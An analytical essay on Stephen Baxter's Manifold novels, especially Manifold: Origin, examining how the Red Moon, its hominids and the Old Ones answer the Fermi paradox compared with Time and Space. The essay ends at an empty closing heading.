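# Stephen Baxter's Manifold: Origin and its answer to the Fermi paradox

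## The Fermi paradox and the first two Manifold novels

*Manifold: Origin* (2001) is a science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter. It is the third of his Manifold novels, all of which concern the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that we would expect other civilisations to have reached or signalled us by now, yet we see no sign of them. Each novel offers a different explanation. "The Manifold" is Baxter's name for the set of parallel universes in which the novels take place, and for the series, which also includes a volume of related stories, *Phase Space* (2002). *Origin* draws on the two earlier novels, *Time* (1999) and *Space* (2000), and its answer is easier to follow after theirs.

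Baxter was born in Liverpool in 1957 and has degrees in mathematics from Cambridge and in engineering from Southampton, according to the introduction to his interview with James Palmer in *Strange Horizons*. His best-known work is perhaps the Xeelee Sequence, a long future history full of alien species, according to an issue about him from *Vector* (2021), the British Science Fiction Association's critical journal.

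### The paradox as an argument

Written out with its premises, the paradox runs as follows:

1. The Galaxy holds hundreds of billions of stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so other intelligent species have had many chances to arise, and to arise long before us.
2. At least one of those species would have learned to travel between the stars and would have settled other systems.
3. Settling the whole Galaxy takes a short time compared with the Galaxy's age.
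4. Therefore they should be here already, or should have left something that we could find.
5. We find nothing.

Anyone who accepts the last statement has to reject one of the first three or explain how the Galaxy could be full of settlers without our noticing.

Premise 3 is the least obvious, but simple arithmetic supports it. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in about 10 million years. That is about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years. Settlers would stop along the way to build new ships, but even if the stops made the process ten times slower, it would take only a hundredth of the Galaxy's age.

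The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who never published anything on it. In *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 report from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Jones collected the memories of Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, three physicists who had been at lunch with Fermi there. All three remembered Fermi asking where everybody was, and York and Teller remembered that the whole table understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. York thought the year was probably 1951. But Konopinski remembered talking on the way to lunch about a cartoon of flying saucers and stolen New York trash cans. *The New Yorker* had printed that cartoon on 20 May 1950, and Jones dates the lunch to that summer.

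York also recalled that Fermi made a series of estimates, from the chance of Earth-like planets to the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York remembered, but only hazily, Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight is impossible, that it never seems worth the effort, or that technological civilisations do not last long enough to manage it. None of these reasons requires that we have always been alone.

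The astrophysicist Michael Hart took that further step in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He begins from what he calls Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, and tries to eliminate every explanation except that they do not exist. He first addresses the idea that the journey is too hard. A ship of mass *M* travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 0.005*Mc*², and fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007*Fc*². If only a third of that energy ends up as motion, the ship needs *F* ≈ 2.14*M*, for a total mass of 3.14*M*. Because the ship must also slow down at the far end, the factor of 3.14 applies twice, which gives a starting mass of about 9.9*M*. The ship leaves with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considers modest.

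Hart then asks whether other civilisations might not have had time to reach us. A frontier of settlement moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses between voyages. Hart takes 2 million years as a round unit, and the Galaxy's history contains about 5,000 such units. If nobody has had time to reach us, the first starfaring species took some 5,000 units to appear and humanity followed it within one. Hart calls this a remarkable coincidence and concludes that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy, although he admits that he does not know why. Baxter (2000) uses the sentence "If they existed, they would be here" as an epigraph in *Space* and credits it to Fermi. None of Jones's witnesses reports those words, which summarise Hart's position better than Fermi's.

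Replies to the paradox fall into three kinds: nobody else exists, others exist but have not come, and others exist but are hidden from us. Hart defends the first. The third includes the zoo hypothesis, on which an advanced civilisation has set the Earth aside as a kind of wildlife reserve. Hart objects to this and every other explanation that depends on what aliens choose to do, because a single civilisation that chose differently would be enough to fill the Galaxy. If the inhabitants of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, for example, they would have to keep that preference ever afterwards, and the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair would have to share it.

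Reid Malenfant, the protagonist of all three novels, makes the same complaint in the prologue to *Space*. He is unconvinced by explanations such as nuclear wars, killer robots and quarantines, because each would have to work on every race in the Galaxy. He also claims that our radio telescopes could detect a civilisation like ours anywhere in the Galaxy. This is an overstatement, because the ordinary radio leakage of such a civilisation would be far too faint to detect at most of those distances. Hart's version does not depend on this claim, because Fact A is only about who is living on Earth.

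### How the series grew

Baxter did not set out to write about the Fermi paradox. In "The Roots of Manifold", an article based on a July 2001 magazine piece and collected in *The Works of Stephen Baxter* on his official website, he traces the project to a story he drafted in 1987 and never published. He disliked the story but wanted to keep two things from it: an unseen race of fairly low-tech aliens who beamed themselves around the Galaxy through teleport links, and a quixotic mission to a "burster", a neutron star (the collapsed core of a dead star) that explodes periodically.

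In 1995 he went back to it and saw that the low-tech aliens could support a series. He began selling stories, some new and some built from old drafts, to the American magazine *SF Age*. They were set in what he called the "Saddle Point" universe. The 1987 piece became one of them under the title "Fusion Summer", which is also the title of a chapter in *Space*.

After a couple of years of this, he started to question his premise. The aliens had nothing better than teleport gates limited to the speed of light, and he wondered why nobody had advanced further. Baxter realised that he had arrived at the Fermi paradox, and that one possible answer was a dangerous universe in which something regularly knocks everybody "back down to pond life". This idea, together with the existing stories, became *Space*.

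So Baxter conceived the second novel, *Space*, first. *Time* grew from a different answer, that we are alone, and from an outline for an end-of-time novel that he had put aside in 1993 because it lacked context. He found the context by linking it to the *Space* material, with the same characters in a "Moorcockian multiverse", named after the fantasy writer Michael Moorcock, whose heroes appear in different forms in many worlds. The rest of *Time* came from an old idea for a *Star Trek* episode about a time paradox that changes destiny. For the last book, Baxter wanted what he calls "spooky" solutions, in which other beings exist but are hiding. By his count, the project took fourteen years, on and off.

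Baxter had low-tech aliens in his stories before he had a reason for them, and he wrote *Space* partly to explain them. The disasters in the novel therefore began as a solution to a plotting problem, though this is no objection to them as a hypothesis about the Galaxy.

### *Time*: mind arose once

In *Manifold: Time*, humans are alone in the universe. Random House Books' extract from the novel includes a summary of the future, addressed to Malenfant. Humans spread across the universe after our era and find life everywhere, but never a mind they did not bring or make. Later they learn that their universe descends from earlier, simpler ones, and that those had no minds either. After the stars go out, humanity's descendants live on for an enormous time, through ages of war and suicide. The last of them, the Downstreamers, decide that history should not have gone this way, and they use up the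 universe's remaining resources to reach back into the past.

They reach back to the early twenty-first century. Malenfant, in this novel a billionaire, plans to prospect an asteroid using leftover Space Shuttle hardware. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, one of his backers, Cornelius Taine of a company called Eschatology, Inc., brings him what may be evidence that the Downstreamers are trying to make contact. Malenfant also finds a gateway on the asteroid Cruithne, and extraordinarily intelligent children begin to appear around the world. At the end these children set off a vacuum collapse. In physics, this could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A disturbance could then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In the novel the collapse also creates many new universes.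 The fan-written TV Tropes page on *Manifold: Time* suggests that this is probably where the universes of the other books come from.

The answer to the Fermi paradox in *Manifold: Time* needs only one assumption, that life is common but intelligence is almost impossibly rare. Humanity's survival to the end of time and its power to act on the past explain what the Downstreamers do about being alone, but not why they are alone.

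The assumption is extreme. The observable universe contains something like 7 × 10²² stars, so for intelligence to arise about once among them, the odds against it must be of that order for each star. Baxter extends the emptiness to the ancestral universes. Malenfant argues in a speech near the start of the book that the solar system took so long to evolve intelligence that it seems unlikely to happen again. This argument has some merit, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, we would expect to have appeared earlier in the Earth's history. But we cannot infer from one planet how slow the process usually is, and a delay of a few billion years is as consistent with odds of one in a thousand as with one in 10²². Hart stops at a similar point, satisfied that we came first but leaving the reason to future biology and planetary science.

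If *Time* is right, we should expect to find simple life on other worlds, perhaps a good deal of it, but no alien signals, ruins or engineering in any galaxy. A single alien artefact would refute it. Observations so far are consistent with it, but also with most rival explanations. Its one odd prediction is that any message we receive will come from our own descendants.

### *Space*: everyone gets knocked back

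*Space* starts from the opposite assumption. In 2020 Malenfant is a sixty-year-old former astronaut who makes his living from lectures that few serious people attend. Nemoto, a young infrared astronomer at a Japanese base on the Moon, invites him there because she believes she has found aliens at work in the solar system. They turn out to be self-replicating machines in the asteroid belt, and humans name them the Gaijin, after the Japanese word for foreigners. Malenfant later finds a "Saddle Point" gateway and travels through the Galaxy looking for the reason nobody came before.

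According to the publisher's synopsis for the 2003 edition of Baxter's *Manifold: Space*, the Moon, Venus and Mars all once had life, and something destroyed it in repeated cycles. Intelligent life starts all over the Galaxy, but an astronomical catastrophe wipes out or sets back everything within a vast region before any species has advanced far enough to protect itself. The next catastrophe is due from a neutron star near the Galaxy's core. By the end Malenfant is helping the Gaijin build a huge sail there to prevent such outbursts, a project that still resembles the quixotic mission of the 1987 story. They know that the sail will not be ready in time to save anyone now alive, but they hope that it will protect whoever evolves afterwards.

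This answer meets Hart's main objection better than the zoo hypothesis or the idea that aliens prefer contemplation. A burst of radiation affects every species in range, whatever its politics or temperament, so nobody has to assume that thousands of civilisations all made the same choice. It also helps explain the timing. In the publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's website, Malenfant and Nemoto wonder why signs of intelligence should suddenly appear now, in every direction. If the last catastrophe set every species back at once, they have all had the same time to recover, and it is less surprising that several reach the stars at about the same time.

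It is still somewhat surprising, though, and algebra shows how much the answer has to assume. Suppose the catastrophes come every *T* years, and the quickest species needs *E* years to get from pond life to starships and a further *S* years to fill the Galaxy. The Galaxy can stay unfilled only if *T* is less than *E* + *S*. Humans have needed *H* years to get this far without being struck again, so *H* is less than *T*. Together, these imply that *H* − *E* is less than *S*, so we must trail the quickest species by less than the time it needs to fill the Galaxy.

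With the earlier figure of 10 million years for *S*, that limit is tight. Earth has had animals for more than 500 million years without a break, so if the catastrophes reduce everything to pond life, *H* is at least 500 million years. Evolution on every other inhabited planet would then have to keep pace with ours to within about 2%. Malenfant's upper estimate of 100 million years for settling the Galaxy loosens this to 20%, which is easier to believe but still hard to accept for millions of separate worlds. Baxter could reply that the disasters are milder, removing civilisations and large animals but leaving plenty of other life. This would fit Earth's fossils better, since they record several mass extinctions. But it would also leave more survivors, and some might recover quickly enough to escape the next catastrophe.

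The theory in *Space* has the advantage of predicting things we could look for. There should be ruins, traces of repeated extinctions at matching dates on more than one planet, and a source in the Galaxy capable of the damage. The sky should be quiet for most of each cycle, then become busy shortly before the end. Nobody has found the ruins or the matching extinctions. Our sky is still quiet, which on this theory could simply mean that it is early in the cycle.

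### The same people in other universes

The two answers cannot both be true of one universe, and the novels are set in different ones. Malenfant and Emma Stoney appear in all three novels, and Nemoto joins them from *Space* onwards, but each novel has different versions of them with different histories. In *Time*, Malenfant is an entrepreneur, and Emma is his ex-wife and employee. In *Space*, he never made a fortune, and Emma died of cancer years before the story opens. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *Space*, found nothing in common between it and *Time* except the protagonist. The books can be read in any order. According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, *Space* takes place in a universe that Malenfant "kick-started" in *Time*, but its plot does not continue that of *Time*.

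SF Encyclopedia's entry on Baxter describes the sequence as a series of alternate-history versions of the Fermi paradox, a format that lets him argue for positions he does not hold. He told Palmer his gut feeling was that a universe with no minds but ours, as in *Time*, would be absurd. He also thought it fairly certain that no civilisation like ours exists on this side of the Galaxy's core. He guessed that other minds are out there and very strange, perhaps with goals quite unlike ours.

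## The Red Moon, its hominids and the parallel Earths

The other intelligent beings in *Origin* are hominids, the novel's word for humans and their close extinct relatives (most specialists now say "hominins"). They live on the Red Moon, a large, habitable world that moves from universe to universe and picks up hominids on the way. Most of the book follows them before Baxter gives his answer to the Fermi paradox, which depends on where they came from.

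### How the Red Moon works

*Origin* (Baxter, 2001) opens in 2015 with Malenfant and his wife Emma, an accountant, in a jet trainer over Africa. Malenfant, a fifty-five-year-old NASA astronaut, has just lost his place on a Shuttle mission. The Moon vanishes and a bigger one replaces it, mostly red, with patches of blue-black and a hint of green. At the same time, a portal appears in the sky, a huge circle rimmed with blue light, and hominids fall out of it to their deaths. Malenfant loses control of the jet, and he and Emma eject. He lands safely, but the portal takes her to the Red Moon.

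The characters gradually work out what is going on:

1. The Red Moon appears beside an Earth and takes the place of its moon, if it has one.
2. The portal opens over that Earth, collects some of the hominids there and drops others from elsewhere.
3. The Red Moon stays for a while, apparently only months in this case.
4. It jumps to another universe and takes everyone on its surface along. To them, one Earth disappears from the sky and a different one replaces it.

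David Langford writes in a notice on Goodreads that the World Engine, a machine at the Red Moon's core, makes the jumps and is failing. Wyrd Smythe writes in a review of the trilogy on the blog Logos Con Carne that the Red Moon has been moving hominids around for millions of years.

In the opening chapters, Malenfant sees only that the new moon is too big. Mark Olson, reviewing *Origin* for the New England Science Fiction Association, describes it as Mars-sized, while a reader on Goodreads calls it four times larger than our Moon. The two descriptions agree if the reader means area, because Mars is nearly twice as wide as the Moon and would cover almost four times as much of the sky at the same distance. If the reader meant width, the new moon would be bigger than the Earth. Mars also has almost nine times the Moon's mass, so at that distance it would raise tides almost nine times as high.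 In TV Tropes' synopsis, the sea floods the coasts and millions of people die.

Olson estimates that the Red Moon visits our universe about every 30,000 years. It cannot visit every Earth that often, because the Daemons, the most advanced hominids in the book, have a million years of recorded history and have never seen it before. Olson counts this as a mistake, but the Red Moon might return to some Earths more often than to others. His objection to the timing is stronger. After long wandering, the Red Moon happens to reach its first really advanced species straight after visiting us. Hart rejected explanations of the empty sky for relying on coincidences of this kind.

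Malenfant talks the US government into a rescue mission and flies to the Red Moon with Nemoto. Emma, meanwhile, survives by attaching herself to a band of hominids. The Red Moon then leaves their Earth with all three on it. Emma eventually finds Malenfant, but he dies of his injuries.

### What the hominids can and cannot think

The band that takes Emma in are Runners, the novel's name for *Homo erectus*, a species that had spread from Africa into Asia by about 1.8 million years ago. Publishers Weekly calls them australopithecines, an older and more ape-like group, but this is surely a mistake. Baxter's Runners are slim, live on open grassland, carry axes and tend fires, which fits *Homo erectus* much better.

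Baxter tells several chapters from inside the mind of a Runner called Fire, whose job is to carry the group's fire in a ball of moss between his hands. Most adults are also named for what they do or how they behave. Dig finds roots, Wood fetches wood, and Loud is noisy. Children have no names. Fire is frightened by anything new and can attend to only one thing at a time, so while he keeps the embers alive, his legs seem to walk by themselves. He knows, without ever having thought about it, that it is safe to walk at midday because the cats and hyenas are asleep.

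Above all, the Runners lack a sense of time. Stone, who bullies the others, drags an old woman called Sing across the savannah on a bed of branches. Twice he drops the branches and forgets that she is on them. When the group reaches its old hearth, he kicks the branches aside, with no idea that he brought them. Fire does remember Sing carrying him as a child, but he experiences the memory as a change of scene in which the leaves are suddenly big and green, then small and yellow again. The Runners build a fire together quickly and skilfully without mentioning it, as their ancestors have done for hundreds of thousands of years. Such a group could cross a continent, but it is hard to see how it could plan something it had never done.

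This resembles a theory the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996). Mithen argued that early humans had separate intelligences for making tools, for understanding animals and plants, and for dealing with each other, and that only modern humans combined them freely. Fire's hands, legs and eyes are a more extreme version of this idea.

The Elves are about three feet tall, with ape-like faces and human-like feet, and they hunt and eat other hominids. The chapters about Shadow, an Elf, have no dialogue, and TV Tropes infers that Elves have no spoken language. A reader's review on LibraryCat reports that some of Baxter's hominids lack long-term consciousness or even self-awareness, and the Elves are probably among them. But after Shadow's own group drives her out, she leads another group back to slaughter it. To do this, she must remember the wrong for a long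 time and get others to act on it without words, which seems well beyond Stone.

The Hams are Neanderthals, and we follow the thoughts of one of them, Joshua. Hams are big and strong, live wherever they like, and can talk. They struggle with things that have no place in their world. TV Tropes reports that they can neither understand a NASA spacecraft nor see it clearly. Baxter applies the same limit to everyone else. Malenfant cannot make out the patterns in the Daemons' technology, and the Daemons cannot comprehend the World Engine. Gord Sellar, in *Lunar New Year Reads, Book #32*, admires the Neanderthal mind more than anything else in the book, and thinks Baxter is right to make early hominids radically different from us without making them stupid. The limit is reasonable as a claim about thought but doubtful as a claim about eyesight, since animals generally notice strange objects very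 well, and even Fire spots the blue light of the portal at once.

The Hams' home is another Earth, the Grey Earth, and they return to it at the end of the novel. Baxter wrote a follow-up story about Nemoto's last years there with them. According to Worlds Without End, it appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in December 2001 as "Grey Earth".

Readers disagree about what the Nutcrackers are. Some take them for a kind of orangutan, while TV Tropes identifies them as *Paranthropus boisei*, a heavy-jawed African hominid that died out more than a million years ago. The name supports the second reading, because a *boisei* skull that Mary Leakey found at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania in 1959 was nicknamed "Nutcracker Man" for its enormous back teeth. The nickname is probably wrong, since chemical studies of *boisei* teeth since 2001 suggest that the species mostly ate grasses or sedges. The orangutan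 comparison also has some basis, as Baxter's Nutcracker-men sleep in trees. Smythe describes them as strong, stocky vegetarians, and TV Tropes ranks them as the least intelligent and most contented hominids on the Red Moon. The Runners are wary of them. When Stone tastes some Nutcracker dung and finds that it is old, Fire is not afraid, because there are none nearby.

The Red Moon also has two groups of people. The first that Malenfant meets are British explorers from a universe where the Empire survived and reached space with the technology and manners of around 1900. They came on purpose, but the Red Moon left their universe before they could go home. One of them let the Elves kill him when he found out it had left.

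The others, the Zealots, follow a preacher called Praisegod Michael, who wants to conquer the Red Moon for God. They control their Runner and Ham slaves with the whip, and the Hams got their Biblical names from the Zealots. Baxter clearly does not think that a more flexible mind makes people kinder, and *Publishers Weekly* notes that Emma comes to prefer the Runners and Hams to these supposedly higher humans.

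### The Daemons and their missing ancestors

The British Earth seems to have diverged from ours only recently. The Daemons' Earth never had a Moon, so it has been different almost from the start. The Red Moon goes there after leaving our Earth, and the Daemons, who look like silverback gorillas, teleport to it to investigate.

High winds constantly sweep the Daemons' planet. Farms cover all of it and, according to TV Tropes, extend from the core to the sky. Each Daemon's full name has one more syllable than her mother's, and the full name of Manekatopokanemahedo, the Daemon who appears most, has nearly fifty thousand syllables. If a generation is twenty years, her lineage is about a million years old, which matches Olson's figure for the Daemons' recorded history.

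In all that time the Daemons have never tried to expand. A single Daemon can design a whole Moon programme, but before the Red Moon arrived nobody had bothered. Smythe quotes a parable that Manekato tells Emma, which the Daemons teach their children as a horror story. A daughter inherits the family Farm and burns it down because she prefers one night of glory to a thousand years of toil. The parable reminds Emma of Achilles, who chose a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one, and she says her own culture finds his story uplifting.

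Smythe groups the Daemons with the Runners, Elves, Nutcrackers and Hams as societies that live within the limits of their resources. But the Daemons do so because they have considered the alternative and dislike it, whereas a Runner could hardly imagine it.

The Daemons also provide the novel's main evidence that all its hominids have a common origin. Olson reports that they have already concluded that they are not native to their planet. Their reasoning, with the steps filled in, goes like this:

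1. A species that evolved on a planet should have ancestors among its fossils and close relatives among its living species.
2. The Daemons have looked for both on their Earth and found neither.
3. Therefore they probably did not evolve there.
4. The Red Moon carries hominids from one Earth to another.
5. Therefore it probably brought their ancestors.

The missing fossils are weak evidence. Chimpanzees and gorillas have left hardly any fossils on our Earth, probably because bone rots quickly in damp forest soils. Nobody had described a chimpanzee fossil until 2005, when researchers published a few teeth from Kenya about half a million years old. A gorilla scientist on our Earth might easily reach the same conclusion as the Daemons and be wrong. The Daemons have had far longer to search, but if their Farms go down to the core, they may have dug up the evidence before anyone thought to look.

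The missing relatives are stronger evidence. A species can lose its close relatives and still have DNA that links it to more distant ones. The aardvark is the only surviving species in its order, but its DNA shows which other mammals it is related to. If the Daemons evolved on their planet, their DNA should likewise show how they are related to its other animals. If they can find no such connection, the natural explanation is that they originated elsewhere.

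The missing Moon is probably better evidence than either. Our Moon most likely formed from a collision early in the Earth's history, before any known life, so an Earth that never had one has developed separately for more than four billion years. If the Daemons were native, evolution would have had to produce gorilla-like relatives of ours again from a separate beginning. It is much easier to believe that the Red Moon brought them there.

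This shows only that the Daemons came from somewhere else. Olson also finds a hint that our Earth is where humanity and all the other hominids began. Baxter gives one as early as the preface, where Manekato tells Emma that humans arose on "an Earth", and that "perhaps it was your Earth". Our Earth passes the Daemons' test, since chimpanzees and gorillas are living relatives of humans and the hominid fossil record in Africa goes back six or seven million years. But an Earth that split from ours in the last few centuries would have the same fossils and apes, so the test cannot identify the original among these near-copies. To find out who started all this, the Daemons lead a party of humans and other hominids into the Red Moon in search of its makers, the Old Ones.

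The lack of a Moon need not rule out a civilisation as old as the Daemons'. The Moon helps to keep the tilt of the Earth's axis between about 22° and 24.5°. Laskar and colleagues (1993) calculated that without it the tilt could wander chaotically between 0° and about 85°, and at the upper end of that range the poles would get more sunlight over a year than the equator. However, they mapped which tilts were possible, not how quickly a planet would move between them. Lissauer and colleagues (2012) simulated the changes over time and found that the tilt usually stays within a band 20° to 25° wide for hundreds of millions of years. That band is wider than ours, but the tilt stays within it for far longer than the Daemons' million years of history. The tilt also varied much less on planets with days shorter than twelve hours, and the Daemons' day could well be short, because it is mainly the Moon's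 tides that have slowed the Earth's spin. The constant gales are harder to justify. In climate models, a faster spin tends to produce narrower and more numerous bands of wind, which need not be stronger, although popular accounts often claim that they would be.

### Baxter's research and what has turned up since

Baxter told Vector that he has always researched his novels heavily. Asked about his research for *Origin* and especially for *Evolution*, his 2002 novel about the whole history of the primates, he said he had read widely, gone to a conference on human evolution and had evolutionary biologists check the manuscript. He also admitted a bias towards "physical" explanations, such as how much energy a hominid needed to find, over vague speculation about its intentions, perhaps because of his background in mathematics and engineering.

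The Runners cross open ground in the midday heat, while their predators sleep, and they depend on fire. Cooking makes food easier to digest, which matters to an animal with a large brain to feed. But we cannot learn from an energy budget what it is like to be a Runner named Fire, including whether he forgets what he was doing five minutes ago or whether his memories feel like the past. To write Fire's chapters, Baxter had to rely on the kind of speculation he distrusts, and they are the most speculative in the book.

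They are also the ones reviewers like least. Christian Sauvé thinks readers can skip most of the non-human viewpoints and still follow the plot, which is probably true. Olson makes the more serious complaint that the behaviour of each kind of hominid would not be so fixed, or so different from that of the others.

Evidence from living apes partly supports both sides. Chimpanzees and bonobos are very closely related, yet chimpanzees are consistently more violent towards their neighbours, so a species can have a temperament of its own. But chimpanzee communities also differ in how they use tools, groom and court, and these differences seem to be learned. The novel has exceptions to Olson's rule. Runners pick up some English, and a human boy stranded on the Red Moon grows up almost as one of them. Renemenagota, a Daemon from a people who have had no wars for a million years, turns violent after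 leaving home and plots to seize power.

The archaeological evidence fits Baxter's Runners better than his Hams. Early humans made much the same kind of stone handaxe for well over a million years, which is the sort of stagnation he describes. Neanderthals were more inventive. In 2016 researchers dated rings of broken stalagmites deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France to about 176,000 years ago, long before modern humans reached the region. The builders must have carried light a long way underground and worked together on something with no obvious practical use.

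Discoveries since 2001 have made Baxter's variety of hominids look less far-fetched. In 2004 researchers announced *Homo floresiensis*, a species from the Indonesian island of Flores that survived until roughly 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall, like Baxter's Elves, and its brain was a third the size of ours, but it seems to have made stone tools. *Homo naledi*, announced in 2015 from a South African cave, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. It lived about 300,000 years ago, when early members of our species were already in Africa.

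In 2010 geneticists identified the Denisovans, a sister group to the Neanderthals, from DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave. For years researchers had little other evidence of them than a few teeth and fragments. In 2025 researchers matched proteins and DNA from a massive skull found at Harbin, in China, to the same group. Baxter uses a machine to bring many kinds of hominid together, but several kinds also coexisted naturally on the real Earth. About 100,000 years ago our species shared the planet with at least Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*.

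The DNA also shows that some of them had children together. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in New Guinea and nearby islands get a few per cent more from Denisovans. In 2018 researchers described a bone fragment from a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

This fits poorly with the novel's sharp divisions between kinds of mind. Children of mixed parentage grew up, found partners and had children of their own, so they must have managed well enough in one community or the other. That would have been difficult if a Neanderthal mind were as different from ours as Joshua's is, although we cannot learn from DNA how well the parents understood each other.

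## Why the sky is empty in Origin, and how this differs from Time and Space

Baxter wanted a "spooky" solution for the third novel, with other minds in hiding. He writes on his website that he eventually found one that was "suitably paranoid" and would also tie the three books together. In 2010 he told Vector that he tended to know the overall shape of series such as Manifold before he started. Both accounts could be true, since he may have planned a book about hidden minds long before he decided who was hiding them.

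### What the characters learn inside the Red Moon

The Daemons lead a party into the Red Moon, where they find the World Engine but not its makers. According to TV Tropes, the chamber at the centre is too large to fit inside the Red Moon, at least without making the moon's gravity much weaker. A hollow half as wide as the Red Moon would remove only an eighth of its volume, so the chamber must be much wider than that. The Daemons manage one jump with the World Engine, presumably the one that takes the Hams home to the Grey Earth.

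Langford writes that the "secret history" of the Manifold is also down there. Smythe says that the characters get only a few glimpses of the distant future, and that the last 20 pages are mostly an explanation of what they think is going on. One reader on Goodreads compares the ending to people discussing a scientific paper. Put together, their explanation is this:

1. In the first universe, as in *Time*, humans were the only minds.
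2. Their descendants lasted almost to its end.
3. The last of them reached back into the deepest past.
4. What they did there produced an infinite set of universes, the Manifold.
5. The Red Moon carries hominids from one of these universes to another.
6. Each kind of mind therefore lives under a sky with nobody else in it.

Baxter directly shows only one part of this, the Red Moon at work. The characters infer, partly from the Daemons' missing fossils, that this has gone on for millions of years. They also infer that somebody intended it.

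In the preface to *Origin*, Manekato tells Emma the history of the first universe. Manekato presents it as fact, but she cannot have seen any of it. Baxter reuses a passage from the start of *Time* almost word for word. In Random House's extract from *Time*, the last Downstreamers are "dogged, all but insane", and in *Origin* they are lonely as well. Baxter also drops the earlier, simpler universes that humans discover in *Time*, so the lonely human universe now seems to be where everything began.

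Manekato's account breaks off just as the last survivors reach into the past, and the making of the Manifold comes only at the end of the book. Langford quotes the line "They made the manifold", and Smythe reports that the new universes apparently come from black holes. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed a similar theory in the 1990s, in which each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants.

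Many of Baxter's universes are more closely related than that. Two separate big bangs would hardly ever produce two Earths with a British Empire, but a universe that splits in two easily would, because both halves share the same past. Langford and Olson both describe the Manifold as branching, which explains the British explorers better than black holes do. An infinite Manifold could contain both kinds of universe.

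The last step, from the Manifold to the empty sky, is another inference, which Emma accepts. In the preface she tells Malenfant, who seems to be dying, that they now know why they were alone. Smythe says that Malenfant dies without finding out why, so perhaps he can no longer hear her.

But the Red Moon's travels explain only why so many universes have hominids, not why those universes have nobody else. Either minds must hardly ever arise without help, as in the first universe, or the Old Ones must have chosen empty universes on purpose.

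### Who the Old Ones were and what they wanted

The characters conclude that the Old Ones were once human. Sellar calls them our "Descendants/Ancestors" and thinks they differ from us as much as we differ from apes. They are descendants because they evolved from humans, and ancestors because they made the universes in which later humans live. This need not be circular, because the first humans could have evolved without help, and Emma's people could be a later version of them in a universe the Old Ones made.

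TV Tropes identifies the Old Ones with the Downstreamers, who lost their physical form after the events of *Time* and became able to see infinitely many universes. Smythe doubts this because the Red Moon and its portal look to him like the work of a more active civilisation. His doubt seems reasonable, since Manekato says that the last minds of the first universe did not want to acquire anything, breed or even learn. It is hard to imagine them building a machine to move hominids about for millions of years, especially one that breaks down. Langford, however, suggests that the Old Ones may not have been so different from "rash, quixotic Malenfant", who might well have built such a machine.

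Reviewers also differ over what the Old Ones were trying to do. TV Tropes gives only the result, that each universe in the Manifold contains an intelligent species. The arrangement in the novel is less tidy. Malenfant and the British explorers belong to the same species but come from different universes, and our own Earth once had Neanderthals as well as modern humans. Still, nobody has neighbours among the stars, which is enough to answer the Fermi paradox but doesn't explain why the Old Ones separated everyone.

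Smythe thinks the Old Ones put us in safe, empty "nursery" universes because they wanted a more interesting existence than they had the first time. A nursery makes sense only if there is danger outside it, and there is plenty in *Space*, where growing species strip whole planets for their resources. If the Manifold includes universes like that one, a young species would be much better off in an empty one. However, Smythe warns that the Old Ones' motive is only a guess, because Baxter tells us almost nothing about them.

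Olson thinks they wanted more time, and he explains the physics behind their problem. The present age of stars began about 10⁸ years after the Big Bang and will end at about 10¹² years. By 10³⁰ years the galaxies will have gone, leaving dead stars to drift alone. Slow proton decay will give each one about 400 watts, less than an electric kettle uses. By 10⁹⁰ years only giant black holes will remain, and by 10¹¹⁰ they will have evaporated too.

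Any minds that survived so long would have to think more and more slowly. Olson assumes the speed of thought is inversely proportional to the age of the universe. If so, the time between 10⁹⁸ and 10⁹⁹ years would feel about as long as the time between one billion and ten billion years. There are a hundred such tenfold steps between now and 10¹¹⁰ years, so a mind that lived through all of them would experience only about a hundred times as much as one that lived through just one.

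With this rule, the limit comes from running out of anything to think with, not from the slowing down. If thought could continue for ever, each further tenfold step would add the same amount of experience, and the total would grow without end. Olson's Old Ones escape the limit by creating an infinite number of parallel branches, which together contain an infinite amount of experience. Each branch presumably runs down like the first, so this would not help any particular mind to live longer. It would satisfy only someone who wanted more thinking to happen, no matter who did it.

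In a more sceptical reading, the SF Encyclopedia entry describes us as iterations in an experiment we cannot understand, and says that Baxter offers no final answer humans could follow. This fits the World Engine, which even the Daemons cannot work out.

The preface best supports the idea that the Old Ones wanted more time and more variety. Manekato says the last minds have two complaints, that their universe is dying and that they have never met anyone else to measure themselves against. She does not mention safety or nurseries. The separation-of-minds reading describes what the Old Ones achieved. The nursery reading depends on what the characters guess at the end, but it would explain why lonely beings would keep everyone apart, which the other two readings do not.

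One possible answer is that minds have to develop apart to become different. Baxter writes on his website that a visit to Australia in 1999 gave him a strong sense of the reality of evolution. Kangaroos struck him as alternative bio-engineering, almost like aliens, because they had evolved on an isolated continent. He credits the trip with inspiring *Evolution*, not *Origin*, but the Daemons are similar. They have had an Earth to themselves for at least a million years, and a human visitor finds them very strange. If the Old Ones wanted company unlike themselves, keeping minds apart would be a reasonable way to get it.

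Baxter soon had doubts about projects of this kind. In January 2001, months before *Origin* came out, Arthur C. Clarke sent him part of a letter by Olaf Stapledon, an earlier British science fiction writer. Stapledon thought a final utopia must somehow redeem the past. This led Baxter to ask what beings who could do anything would still want. He decided it would be "morally vacuous" for them to wipe out the past, and that making copies of people with happier lives would be no better, since the originals would still have suffered. The result was *Transcendent* (2005), a novel in another series, but the objection also applies to the Old Ones, whose new universes do nothing to redeem the trillions of years of war and suicide in the first one.

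### The three answers side by side

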